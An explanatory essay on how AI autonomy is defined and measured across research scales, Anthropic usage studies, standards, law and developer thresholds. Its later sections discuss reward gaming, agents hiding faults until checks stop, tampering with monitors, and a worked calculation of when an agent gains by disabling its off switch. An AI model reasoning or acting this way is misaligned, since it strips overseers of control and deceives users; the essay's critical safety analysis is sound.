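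On the goal complexity scale, forming one's own goals is a skill that appears only at the top grade, GC.5. An agent at that grade can generate its own goals without limit, interpret vague objectives, and do everything the lower grades require. The curious robot in the museum basement chooses its own destinations but can't plan and balance dozens of subgoals, so it would probably get GC.1 or GC.2, the same as a robot whose owner chose the destinations.

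### A level for forming objectives

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler scale from a 1990 work by Zeigler on intelligent control. A level 1 system achieves objectives set for it, a level 2 system can adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives.

Adewumi and colleagues prefer Zeigler's scale to a six-level scale for vehicles because Zeigler's allows for a system that forms objectives. A car at Level 5 on the vehicle scale would probably be only at level 2 on Zeigler's, because its passenger still chooses the destination.

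Zeigler's levels leave out supervision, so Adewumi and colleagues define "fully autonomous AI" as a system that is at level 3 and also lacks responsible human oversight. Like Luck and d'Inverno's definition, the scale doesn't separate subgoals from new objectives. Agents set themselves subgoals in almost any long task, so many current agents are at level 3 if subgoals count. If only final goals count, there is no good evidence that any current agent is at level 3.

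### What people let a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people actually give agents, which a scale can't show. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it measures how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working to when it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it.

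Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The biggest change was at the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. For example, a faster model finishes the same work sooner, so it looks less autonomous.

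By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Someone who approves each action beforehand rarely needs to interrupt. Either count alone would therefore be a misleading measure of how closely experienced users supervise Claude.

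Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35 per cent). Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so this part of its measured autonomy depends on training as well as on the user.

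The researchers could see only individual actions by the customers' agents, such as running a piece of code. About 73 per cent of these actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there wasn't one. The figures also come from a developer studying its own products, and the researchers couldn't check the underlying records by hand because of privacy constraints.

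Autonomy can also be measured by who makes the decisions, which is separate from how long the agent runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each important decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to Claude or to the user. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

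This measure comes closer than turn length to showing who sets the goals, because it separates choosing the work from doing it. But planning decisions include the choice of approach, so making 30 per cent of them doesn't mean that Claude chose 30 per cent of the goals. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of the total and presumably where people delegate most.

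### How much research does Claude "lead"?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The word comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates how far AI has automated each of more than sixty research tasks:

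| Rating | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with things like looking up facts |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does |
| 3 | Does large parts of the task under close direction |
| 4 | "Leads": does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

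A person still makes the request at rating 4, so Claude can lead a task it didn't choose. Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of its research at rating 3 or above and none of the areas it measured at rating 5. In Anthropic's version of the top rating, as Mint describes it, the system would also identify the problem to work on. Epoch AI's wording doesn't require this, so two companies using the same scale could disagree about whether a system that completed an assigned task alone had reached the top rating.

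The headline figure depends heavily on the boundary between ratings 3 and 4. Suppose Claude was already doing most of a task in February under an engineer's close direction. If she had relaxed her supervision by August, the task would have moved into the 26 per cent even if Claude had become no better at it. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective".

Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a survey about its models, partly because of the sample size and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Work records may avoid some of these problems, but Anthropic still produced the new figures itself.

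Agents that lead their tasks can also be under constant supervision. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 decisions over the month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition of autonomy excludes intervention by "humans or others", so the blocked actions count against the agents' autonomy even though no person was involved.

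### Why time horizons measure capability

People often cite METR's "time horizon" as evidence of autonomy. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, tests an AI agent on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 5 hours and b is 1, the agent should complete about 83 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of five-hour tasks and 20 per cent of twenty-hour tasks.

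The five hours are how long a person would take, and the agent might finish the same task in twenty minutes. METR tests agents without human help or real-world consequences, so h doesn't depend on how much freedom an agent has in use. If a company made its agent ask permission before every command, the agent would have much less autonomy, but the model's time horizon would stay the same.

Anthropic's February study compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile of turns. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, but says that together they suggest people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. The comparison adds little support for this, because a 42-minute turn could include a task that would take a person five hours. The steady rise in turn length between model releases is better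 evidence.

METR's latest usable value is a lower bound of 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR described as near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites this finding of "at least" 16 hours and says the model "could work for" that long, but the figure means that the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long.

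A long time horizon on METR's tasks may not carry over to other kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that the tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

### Who people hold responsible

Describing an agent's autonomy differently can change how people judge what it does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and its user had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

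Three groups each read a different version. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI decided for itself to seek power and hacked the accounts to pay for it.

| What the AI chose | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
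| The method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants held the AI more responsible than the user when the AI chose the method. The causal ratings did not change significantly when the AI also chose the goal, which suggests that people care more about how independently a system acts than about where its goals come from. But each group had only slightly more than 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. (The reported group sizes add up to 162, but Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people.) The third version also introduced a desire for power, so it changed more than the source of the goal. Participants still gave the user a causal rating of 48 in that version, even though the user had chosen neither the goal nor the method.

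Factors other than autonomy also affected participants' judgments. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants consistently judged the person more causal. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the user, but not to the AI. The stories were invented, and a court would consider much else, but the results suggest that a company could draw blame away from its customers by emphasising how much its agent decides for itself.

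### One overnight agent, three arrangements

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a payroll program that rounds some wages wrongly. The agent works for eight hours while she sleeps and changes its approach when a fix fails. It can't release the fixed program until she approves it.

In a second arrangement, she gives the agent access to the company's programs but no task, and it decides to repair the payroll program. She still has to approve the result. In a third, she assigns the repair but lets the agent release it without her approval, keeping only the power to switch the agent off. The scores below come from applying the wording of each scale to the three cases.

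| Scale or measure | Assigned task, with approval | Self-chosen task, with approval | Assigned task, without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 | Level 4, if she counts as its user | Level 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.3 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.5 if it can set goals without limit, otherwise GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Zeigler | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
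| Epoch AI | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Longest turn | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| User's share of planning decisions | Some | Almost none | Some |
| METR's time horizon | The model's value | The same | The same |

The first and second arrangements differ only in where the task comes from. Zeigler's level and the user's share of planning decisions both change with this difference, and the grade for goal complexity may change too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy grade and Epoch AI's rating stay the same. Feng and colleagues' scale is hard to apply to the second arrangement because it defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, and in that arrangement nobody makes one.

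Removing the approval step has nearly the opposite effect. The agent would score higher on the scales from Feng and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Epoch AI, but would stay at level 2 on Zeigler's. On Anthropic's version of the automation scale, it might stay at 4 because the programmer identified the problem.

The efficacy of an agent that changes a working payroll system by itself is harder to grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments in which people carry out what the agent proposes, and physical environments. The payroll agent doesn't clearly fit any of these, although it could leave hundreds of people with the wrong wages.

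The turn lasts eight hours in all three arrangements, so its length doesn't distinguish them, even though it is more than ten times the 99.9th percentile in Anthropic's February study. Even Zeigler's scale becomes hard to apply if the programmer tells the agent to "find something worth fixing". The agent would still choose the payroll program, but one assessor might rate it level 3 for making that choice and another might rate it level 2 for following her instruction.

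## How do standards and laws define autonomy?

The agent that repairs the payroll program overnight has enough autonomy to meet the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which requires only some independence from people. But it wouldn't count as autonomous under the main international standard for AI vocabulary, which requires that a system be able to change its own goal or field of use.

### Changing a goal without oversight

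*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is a voluntary international standard. It reserves "autonomous" for a system that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without "external intervention, control or oversight". A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions is only "automated". The standard ranks autonomy above all its grades of automation. At the highest of these grades, full automation, a system can complete its entire mission without outside intervention.

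Most machines that people call autonomous would therefore count as automated rather than autonomous. A driverless taxi, for example, may cross a city without help, but it can't change its own intended use.

The definition is still less demanding than Totschnig's full autonomy, which requires that an agent be able to revise its final goal. Because of the word "or", a machine could qualify by changing only its domain of use. Suppose a robot's makers intend it to deliver parcels to houses, but it learns to use lifts and starts delivering inside hospitals. Its goal is still delivery, yet it would count as autonomous if nobody could intervene.

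ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy is ambiguous about oversight. It may mean that the system makes the change by itself, in which case a robot that rewrote its goal while an engineer watched could still be autonomous, or it may mean that nobody oversees the system at all. ISO/IEC's definition of the opposite property, "heteronomy", supports the second reading because it covers any system constrained by outside intervention, control or oversight. On that reading, the engineer could end the robot's autonomy by fitting a stop button, without changing its software. The definition would then combine where a system's goal comes from with whether anyone retains authority over the system. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI standards, treats levels of autonomy and the supervision of autonomous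 systems as separate topics.

ISO/IEC also define an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A machine that replaced its objectives would meet the definition of autonomy, but it might no longer be an AI system under the standard, because people wouldn't have defined its new objectives.

Other standards bodies use the word differently. BSI (2024), Britain's national standards body, has drafted a vocabulary for the "future flight" sector that represents autonomy on a scale of human oversight and control. A drone that flies a fixed route with little supervision could rank as highly autonomous on such a scale and still have no autonomy under ISO/IEC 22989.

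### Some independence is enough

Many governments have modelled their definitions of AI systems on that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Until November 2023, the OECD's definition referred to "human-defined objectives", as ISO/IEC's does. It now refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". This wording doesn't require an AI system to have any particular level of autonomy.

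The old definition also contained the phrase "operate with varying levels", which the OECD dropped because readers might think that a single system's autonomy was supposed to change over time. For a coding agent, that would often be true, since a user can turn approvals off one day and back on the next.

The OECD's explanatory memorandum of March 2024 describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated autonomy to it. Delegation is therefore compatible with autonomy, whereas Ferreira treats the two as opposites. The memorandum also explains how an objective can be implicit. For example, a driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights without the program stating the rule's purpose, such as avoiding accidents. The OECD's more recent work still treats autonomy as operational independence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026)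 draws on a 2026 OECD publication for the idea that autonomy is an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance.

Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, follows most of the OECD's revised wording but makes autonomy part of the test for what counts as an AI system. It covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, an introductory passage used to interpret the Act, explains that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and can operate without human intervention.

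The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February and formally adopted in July, set a very low threshold for autonomy. They exclude systems designed to work only with full manual involvement. A system qualifies if it can generate an output that no person has manually controlled or exactly specified, even if a person has to supply every input. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

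Because the threshold is this low, the autonomy requirement excludes very little software. A thermostat would seem to meet it, and falls outside the definition because the definition also requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people to carry out operations automatically. The Commission also excludes a traditional chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula.

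The Commission claims that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", but a thermostat seems to act independently without inferring anything. The Act's coverage seems to depend mostly on inference. Conventus Law's *EU*, a legal commentary on the guidelines, calls the Act's definition opaque and argues that the guidelines make it less clear.

The guidelines are more helpful on objectives, which they divide into explicit and implicit. Explicit objectives are those the developer encodes, such as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are those people can deduce from a system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions, and they may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. An implicit objective resembles Hubinger and colleagues' behavioural objective. In CoinRun, the reward for reaching the coin was explicit, while "go right" could count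 as an implicit objective that nobody chose. Under the Act, a system can therefore have an objective its developer never intended, but that objective doesn't make the system more autonomous in the Act's sense.

The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose", the use its provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. Many of the Act's duties depend on the intended purpose.

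The EU's new machinery regulation also defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. The German research institute bidt points out that, under this definition, a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of these functions failed. It suggests that it would be more natural to say the machine had stopped being safe.

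### Why the driving standard avoids the word

The six levels of driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, which the engineering association SAE International developed jointly with ISO. J3016 lists "autonomous" among the terms it doesn't use, along with "self-driving" and "robotic".

SAE International explains that researchers in robotics and AI had long used "autonomous" for systems with "the ability and authority" to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People then began to apply the word to a system's entire operation, until it meant much the same as "automated". Some now use it only for Level 5, others use it for every level, and some American states define it in law as about Level 3 and above.

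Calling a car "autonomous" can also obscure its dependence on outside help. If a car needs data from other vehicles or a control centre to do something important, SAE International would call it "cooperative" rather than "autonomous". By that usage, a car could drive with no person involved and still not be autonomous.

SAE International's last objection is that autonomy means self-government in law, whereas even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Running on algorithms can't rule out autonomy, because even a machine that chose all its own goals would run on them. The point about obeying commands is stronger, and it is also why a driverless taxi fails ISO/IEC's definition.

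J3016 excludes the choice of destination from the driving task. Software might choose where each driverless taxi in a fleet goes next, but it would do so for purposes set by a dispatcher. We can therefore infer little from a car's automation level about where its goals come from.

SAE International is just as wary of the word "control", because people who hear that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly conclude that she has lost all authority over the car. For example, a passenger in a car without a steering wheel may still be able to pull an emergency stop lever.

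The levels describe what a manufacturer designed a feature to do, not how well it does it. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has the role of taking over when the system issues a takeover request, and the car remains at Level 3. J3016 imposes no requirements, so a legislature has to decide what legal duties a driver has at each level.

### One overnight agent under two wordings

The table shows how the ISO/IEC and EU wordings apply to the payroll agent, first with its assigned task and morning approval, then in several variations.

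| Arrangement | Autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989? | Enough autonomy for the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned repair, with approval in the morning | No, because the goal is fixed and the programmer oversees the result | Yes |
| Assigned repair, with approval before every command | No | Yes, because the agent still works out each command |
| Freely chosen goals, with a programmer who can stop it | Depends on what "without oversight" means | Yes |
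| Freely chosen goals, with nobody able to intervene | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed script that makes the same edits every night | No | Arguably, but it isn't an AI system because it doesn't infer anything |

Every version of the agent that uses a language model counts as autonomous under the EU definition, because Recital 12 sets a minimum amount of operational independence and the agent exceeds it even when the programmer checks every command. Under the ISO/IEC definition, whether the agent is autonomous depends on whether it can change its goal and, on the stricter reading, on who has authority over it.

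The word "capable" makes the ISO/IEC test harder to apply to the first arrangement. The agent kept to the payroll task on this night, but the same model might take up a different goal if it found a more serious fault. An assessor would have to decide whether that possibility makes the agent capable of modifying its goal, and the records from one uneventful night wouldn't be enough to decide this.

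The different verdicts don't change the company's duties under the AI Act, since the Act uses its own definition and ISO/IEC 22989 is voluntary. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems that meet the Act's definition won't face any requirements under it. An agent that fixes rounding errors probably doesn't fall into any of the Act's high-risk areas, but a system that a provider intends for filtering job applications does, even if it runs on the same model.

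The choice of definition could matter a great deal in a contract. If a hospital banned "autonomous AI" from its computers, the ban would affect almost nothing on the market under ISO/IEC's definition, but it could cover software as simple as a spam filter under the EU's threshold.

### Where the degree of autonomy matters in law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be commensurate with their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A provider whose recruitment system rejects applicants by itself would probably need stronger safeguards than one whose system only suggests a ranking. The provider wouldn't have to show where the system's goals came from.

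The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a broad range of tasks, such as the large language model inside the coding agent. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes, as Gipiškis and colleagues explain, that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), but a model can also qualify in other ways.

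One of those ways is for the Commission to designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The criteria include the model's number of parameters, its users, and evaluations of its capabilities, which can consider its "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. The annex doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much, or how to measure it. A model's operational independence depends on the agent that developers build around it, so the criterion makes more sense if it refers to how much the model could do alone if a developer allowed it to.

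Providers of these models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Most of the detail is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers can demonstrate compliance by following it.

The risks that signatories must assess include loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists the capability to operate autonomously as a possible source of systemic risk. It separately lists a model's tendency to resist changes to its goals, as a propensity. A developer therefore has to consider both what a model can do alone and what it tends to pursue, which a single "level of autonomy" would not distinguish.

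Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. When an authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and the company behind the system takes on much of the responsibility. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

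*Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability for AI agents, uses the British Act as a case study and proposes a preliminary scale of autonomy for assigning responsibility when agents cause harm. The comparison is useful, but road traffic law already specifies much of how a car should drive. A coding agent has no equivalent of the Highway Code, so a court would have less to judge its behaviour against.

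### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies have also set thresholds at which they must add safeguards. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a beta version released in December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories. A model would reach the "high" level if, for example, it could carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks in a real company's code that would be a significant step towards improving itself. A model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal human instruction would reach "critical".

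OpenAI dropped "model autonomy" as a tracked category in April 2025 and introduced "AI self-improvement". The new "high" threshold was an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model could cross this threshold with little operational independence, since it could have this effect while a person directs all its work. OpenAI moved "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of research categories, which it would study without the same formal thresholds.

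Anthropic made a similar change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first version, from 2023, made early signs of autonomous capability a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a threshold for automating AI research. It kept general autonomy as a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing. A model would reach the checkpoint if it could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Like METR's time horizon, the checkpoint measured capability more than the freedom users gave a model.

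In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy, and companies can generally change such thresholds without new legislation.

Neither company's 2025 research thresholds required a model to have chosen its own goals. But if a model crossed Anthropic's lower threshold, the company committed, as a safeguard, to identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing "misaligned goals" and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

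## Does the origin of a system's goals change its risk and the oversight it needs?

Anthropic's 2025 policy covered both what a model could do and what it pursued, and researchers disagree about which matters more. LeCun thinks built-in objectives can make a machine easier to control, but his critics reply that nobody knows how to write objectives good enough for that. Other researchers think the origin of a machine's goals hardly matters. They are more concerned about how capably it pursues them, how much control people have given up, or whether it should have goals at all.

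### Guardrails inside the planner

In a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* partly transcribes, LeCun says AI systems should be controllable and safe by design, whereas developers rely on fine-tuning to make language models safe. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model tends to respond. A model trained to refuse thousands of harmful requests may still comply with a harmful request unlike any of them.

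A machine built to LeCun's design would check the predicted result of a plan before acting on it. Suppose a kitchen robot's cost function adds a penalty of 1,000 to any plan in which its world model predicts a force of more than 50 newtons on a person. The shortest way to the sink would score 3, but the robot would have to push past a child with a force of 80 newtons, which raises the score to 1,003. A longer way round scores 7, so the robot takes it. If its owner tells it to hurry, it will still go round the child unless the configurator changes the weights enough to outweigh the penalty.

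LeCun said in a lecture that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the risk to that of aircraft, which engineers and regulators keep low through careful work.

His case is strongest where a designer can describe the danger by something the machine measures, such as force, speed or temperature. Even then, a robot with a faulty world model may hit the child with a force of 80 newtons after predicting 40.

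LeCun also wants drives that make a machine kind. He suggests that the machine could find human company and praise rewarding, take pleasure in the joy of people nearby, and find their pain unpleasant, although no sensor measures these things directly.

### A learned score for kindness

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that LeCun's design could lead to powerful AI, and even to AI that is kind. His objection is that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost to get the kindness. LeCun's paper covers the subject in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer might carry them out:

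1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it moves around.
2. Pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against the total.
4. Train a neural network to predict this score from any frame.
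5. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost, alongside hunger and curiosity.

With equal weights, an ordinary evening in a care home might score 7, 6, 8 and 3 on the four good things and lose 1 point for pain, for a total of 23. Byrnes then imagines a machine that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin until they are delirious and keep thanking it. That scene could score 10 on all four and lose nothing for pain, for a total of 40.

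He doesn't claim that the machine would necessarily build such a ward. People know heroin would feel good, but most don't seek it out. The machine would choose plans partly through its critic, the component that learns to estimate future costs, and the critic might rate the ward badly. But then two learned components have to judge unfamiliar situations correctly. The frozen score has to rate scenes unlike any the human raters saw, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the machine has tried.

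Planning makes errors in either component more serious, because a search for the highest-scoring plan also tends to find plans whose score the machine has overestimated. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that watches films of happy people because they raise its score. It starts making its own films and finds that an odd texture raises the score much further. It might then play the texture on a loop and have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

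A frozen score can also become inaccurate as the machine learns. In LeCun's design, the cost module's input is the machine's estimate of the state of the world, not raw video. If the way the machine represents a smiling face changes, a score that was accurate for the old representation could be wrong for the new one.

One proposed repair is a separate monitor that records how much the kindness terms contribute to each plan, compared with terms for power, resources or novelty. Battery use could reasonably dominate the planning of a single arm movement, but concern for people should usually dominate a plan for the whole day. If the proportions looked wrong, or the situation was new, the machine would stop and plan again. This could catch a robot that neglected a patient to save power. It wouldn't catch the drugged ward, because the faulty kindness score would dominate that plan and the proportions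 would look right. The monitor could also fail in unfamiliar situations, or the machine could tamper with it.

A more ambitious version adds critics that check plans against human knowledge of ethics, psychology and other subjects. People disagree about ethics, and even if everyone accepted one person's judgment, an engineer would still need a way to turn it into a training signal that worked in situations that person had never considered.

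Byrnes has shown that LeCun's published sketch gives little reason to expect success, but not that every built-in cost would fail, since he had to guess at LeCun's method. He thinks researchers should stop other work on the design until somebody has solved the problem. His objection would apply equally if the robot received its kindness score by radio from a computer in another building. LeCun's rule that nobody may modify the intrinsic cost makes the built-in version riskier, because it would preserve a mistake as well as keep a good drive from drifting.

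### Rewards that the user can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) would let the reward change. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years, and to receive "grounded" rewards that measure what their actions did. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would depend on whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty, whereas today an expert might score the recipe by reading it. They argue that if human raters judge every action in advance, an agent can't discover a better strategy than the raters can recognise.

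A person would still choose the goal. If a user asked an agent to improve her fitness, a neural network might choose a reward such as

reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps

and for someone learning Spanish it might use exam results. The agent would learn to increase this reward, while a slower process adjusted the weights according to how satisfied the user was. If the agent made her walk so much that she was exhausted, her complaints would lower w₃. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning.

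This arrangement has features of both assigned and built-in goals. The user sets the aim, but the machine itself computes the reward and determines which measurements matter.

Silver and Sutton give three reasons why learning from experience could be safer than a fixed objective. The agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. People could gradually correct a bad reward function, before a machine told to make paper clips used up the world's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may slow AI's attempts to improve itself. They accept that agents pursuing goals over long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

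Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that an agent could score well on each of the proposed rewards by doing something dangerous. It could force the user to exercise forever, or attach her step counter to a paint shaker. If it had five years to improve her Spanish score, it could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner. If the reward includes her satisfaction, it could threaten her until she says she is satisfied.

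He doesn't think adjusting the weights would help. Suppose the slower process can choose among rewards based on 100 different measurements. If every combination has a dangerous way to score well, even a clever method will pick a dangerous one. He also points out that feedback arrives after the agent has acted. This is soon enough if the agent has planned too many walks, but too late if it has copied itself to another computer or changed its own reward function.

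Engineers already deal with badly chosen rewards by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but it would stop working once an agent could anticipate the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well until the engineers stopped checking. This is also a problem for LeCun's comparison with aircraft, because engineers make aircraft safer by investigating faults that the aircraft can't deliberately hide.

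One possible remedy is a reward that covers only a short period, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent rewarded only for the next hour has little reason to spend five years accumulating money. Byrnes agrees that this might help, but the agent would then lose the ability to make long-term plans, which is much of what Silver and Sutton want from it.

A reader of his essay suggested that developers may have to solve the problem anyway, because a system that games its objectives may be unable to reach extreme capabilities. This is plausible when the cheating makes the product useless, but it is less reassuring about an agent that does excellent work whenever honest work scores best.

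Byrnes's examples make it hard to trust a reward built from heart rates and exam results. They don't establish his stronger claim, that people could be "all-but-certain" that a powerful agent with such a reward was only pretending to be kind. He lists ways to exploit the reward but reports no experiment showing which of them training would produce. His more modest claim, that nobody yet has a reward function they have strong reason to trust in such an agent, is easier to defend.

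### Instrumental convergence

Even a machine with a harmless goal can have a reason to resist control. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. One is staying in operation, which Byrnes illustrates with a quote from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Others are acquiring resources and keeping the goal unchanged.

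The argument takes only a little algebra. Let V be the value that an agent places on completing its work, p the probability that somebody will stop it first, and c the cost of disabling its off switch, which includes the risk of getting caught. Then

value of leaving the switch alone = (1 − p)V

value of disabling it = V − c

The agent does better by disabling the switch whenever the cost, c, is less than pV. If V is 100 and p is 0.1, it should disable the switch at any cost below 10. The condition is the same whether the agent is fetching coffee because its owner asked or exploring the building because its designer gave it a reward for novelty.

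The origin of the goal may still matter because it can affect p, the chance of an interruption. Fetching one coffee takes a few minutes, so p might be 0.001, and disabling the switch would be worthwhile only if the loss from doing so were below 0.1. Curiosity has no end point, and the chance that someone will stop a curious robot over a year might be 0.5, so disabling the switch would be worthwhile even at a loss of up to 50. Built-in drives tend to be open-ended, but people can assign open-ended goals too, such as keeping a shop's shelves stocked.

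More frequent supervision can strengthen the incentive. A supervisor who stops the robot every day raises p, unless the robot's objective counts stopping on request as part of doing its job well. She can also raise c by putting the switch where the robot can't reach it.

Byrnes applies the argument to three drives that LeCun proposes. A robot that avoids hunger might flatter people into recharging it, or find a way to recharge without asking. A robot that avoids pain has a reason to control anybody who might hurt it, and a curious robot has a reason to escape people who give it dull work. He argues that removing these drives wouldn't be enough, since the wish to design a better solar cell could have the same effect. Many people are hungry and curious and still make good colleagues, but he thinks this is because they also care about other people and social rules.

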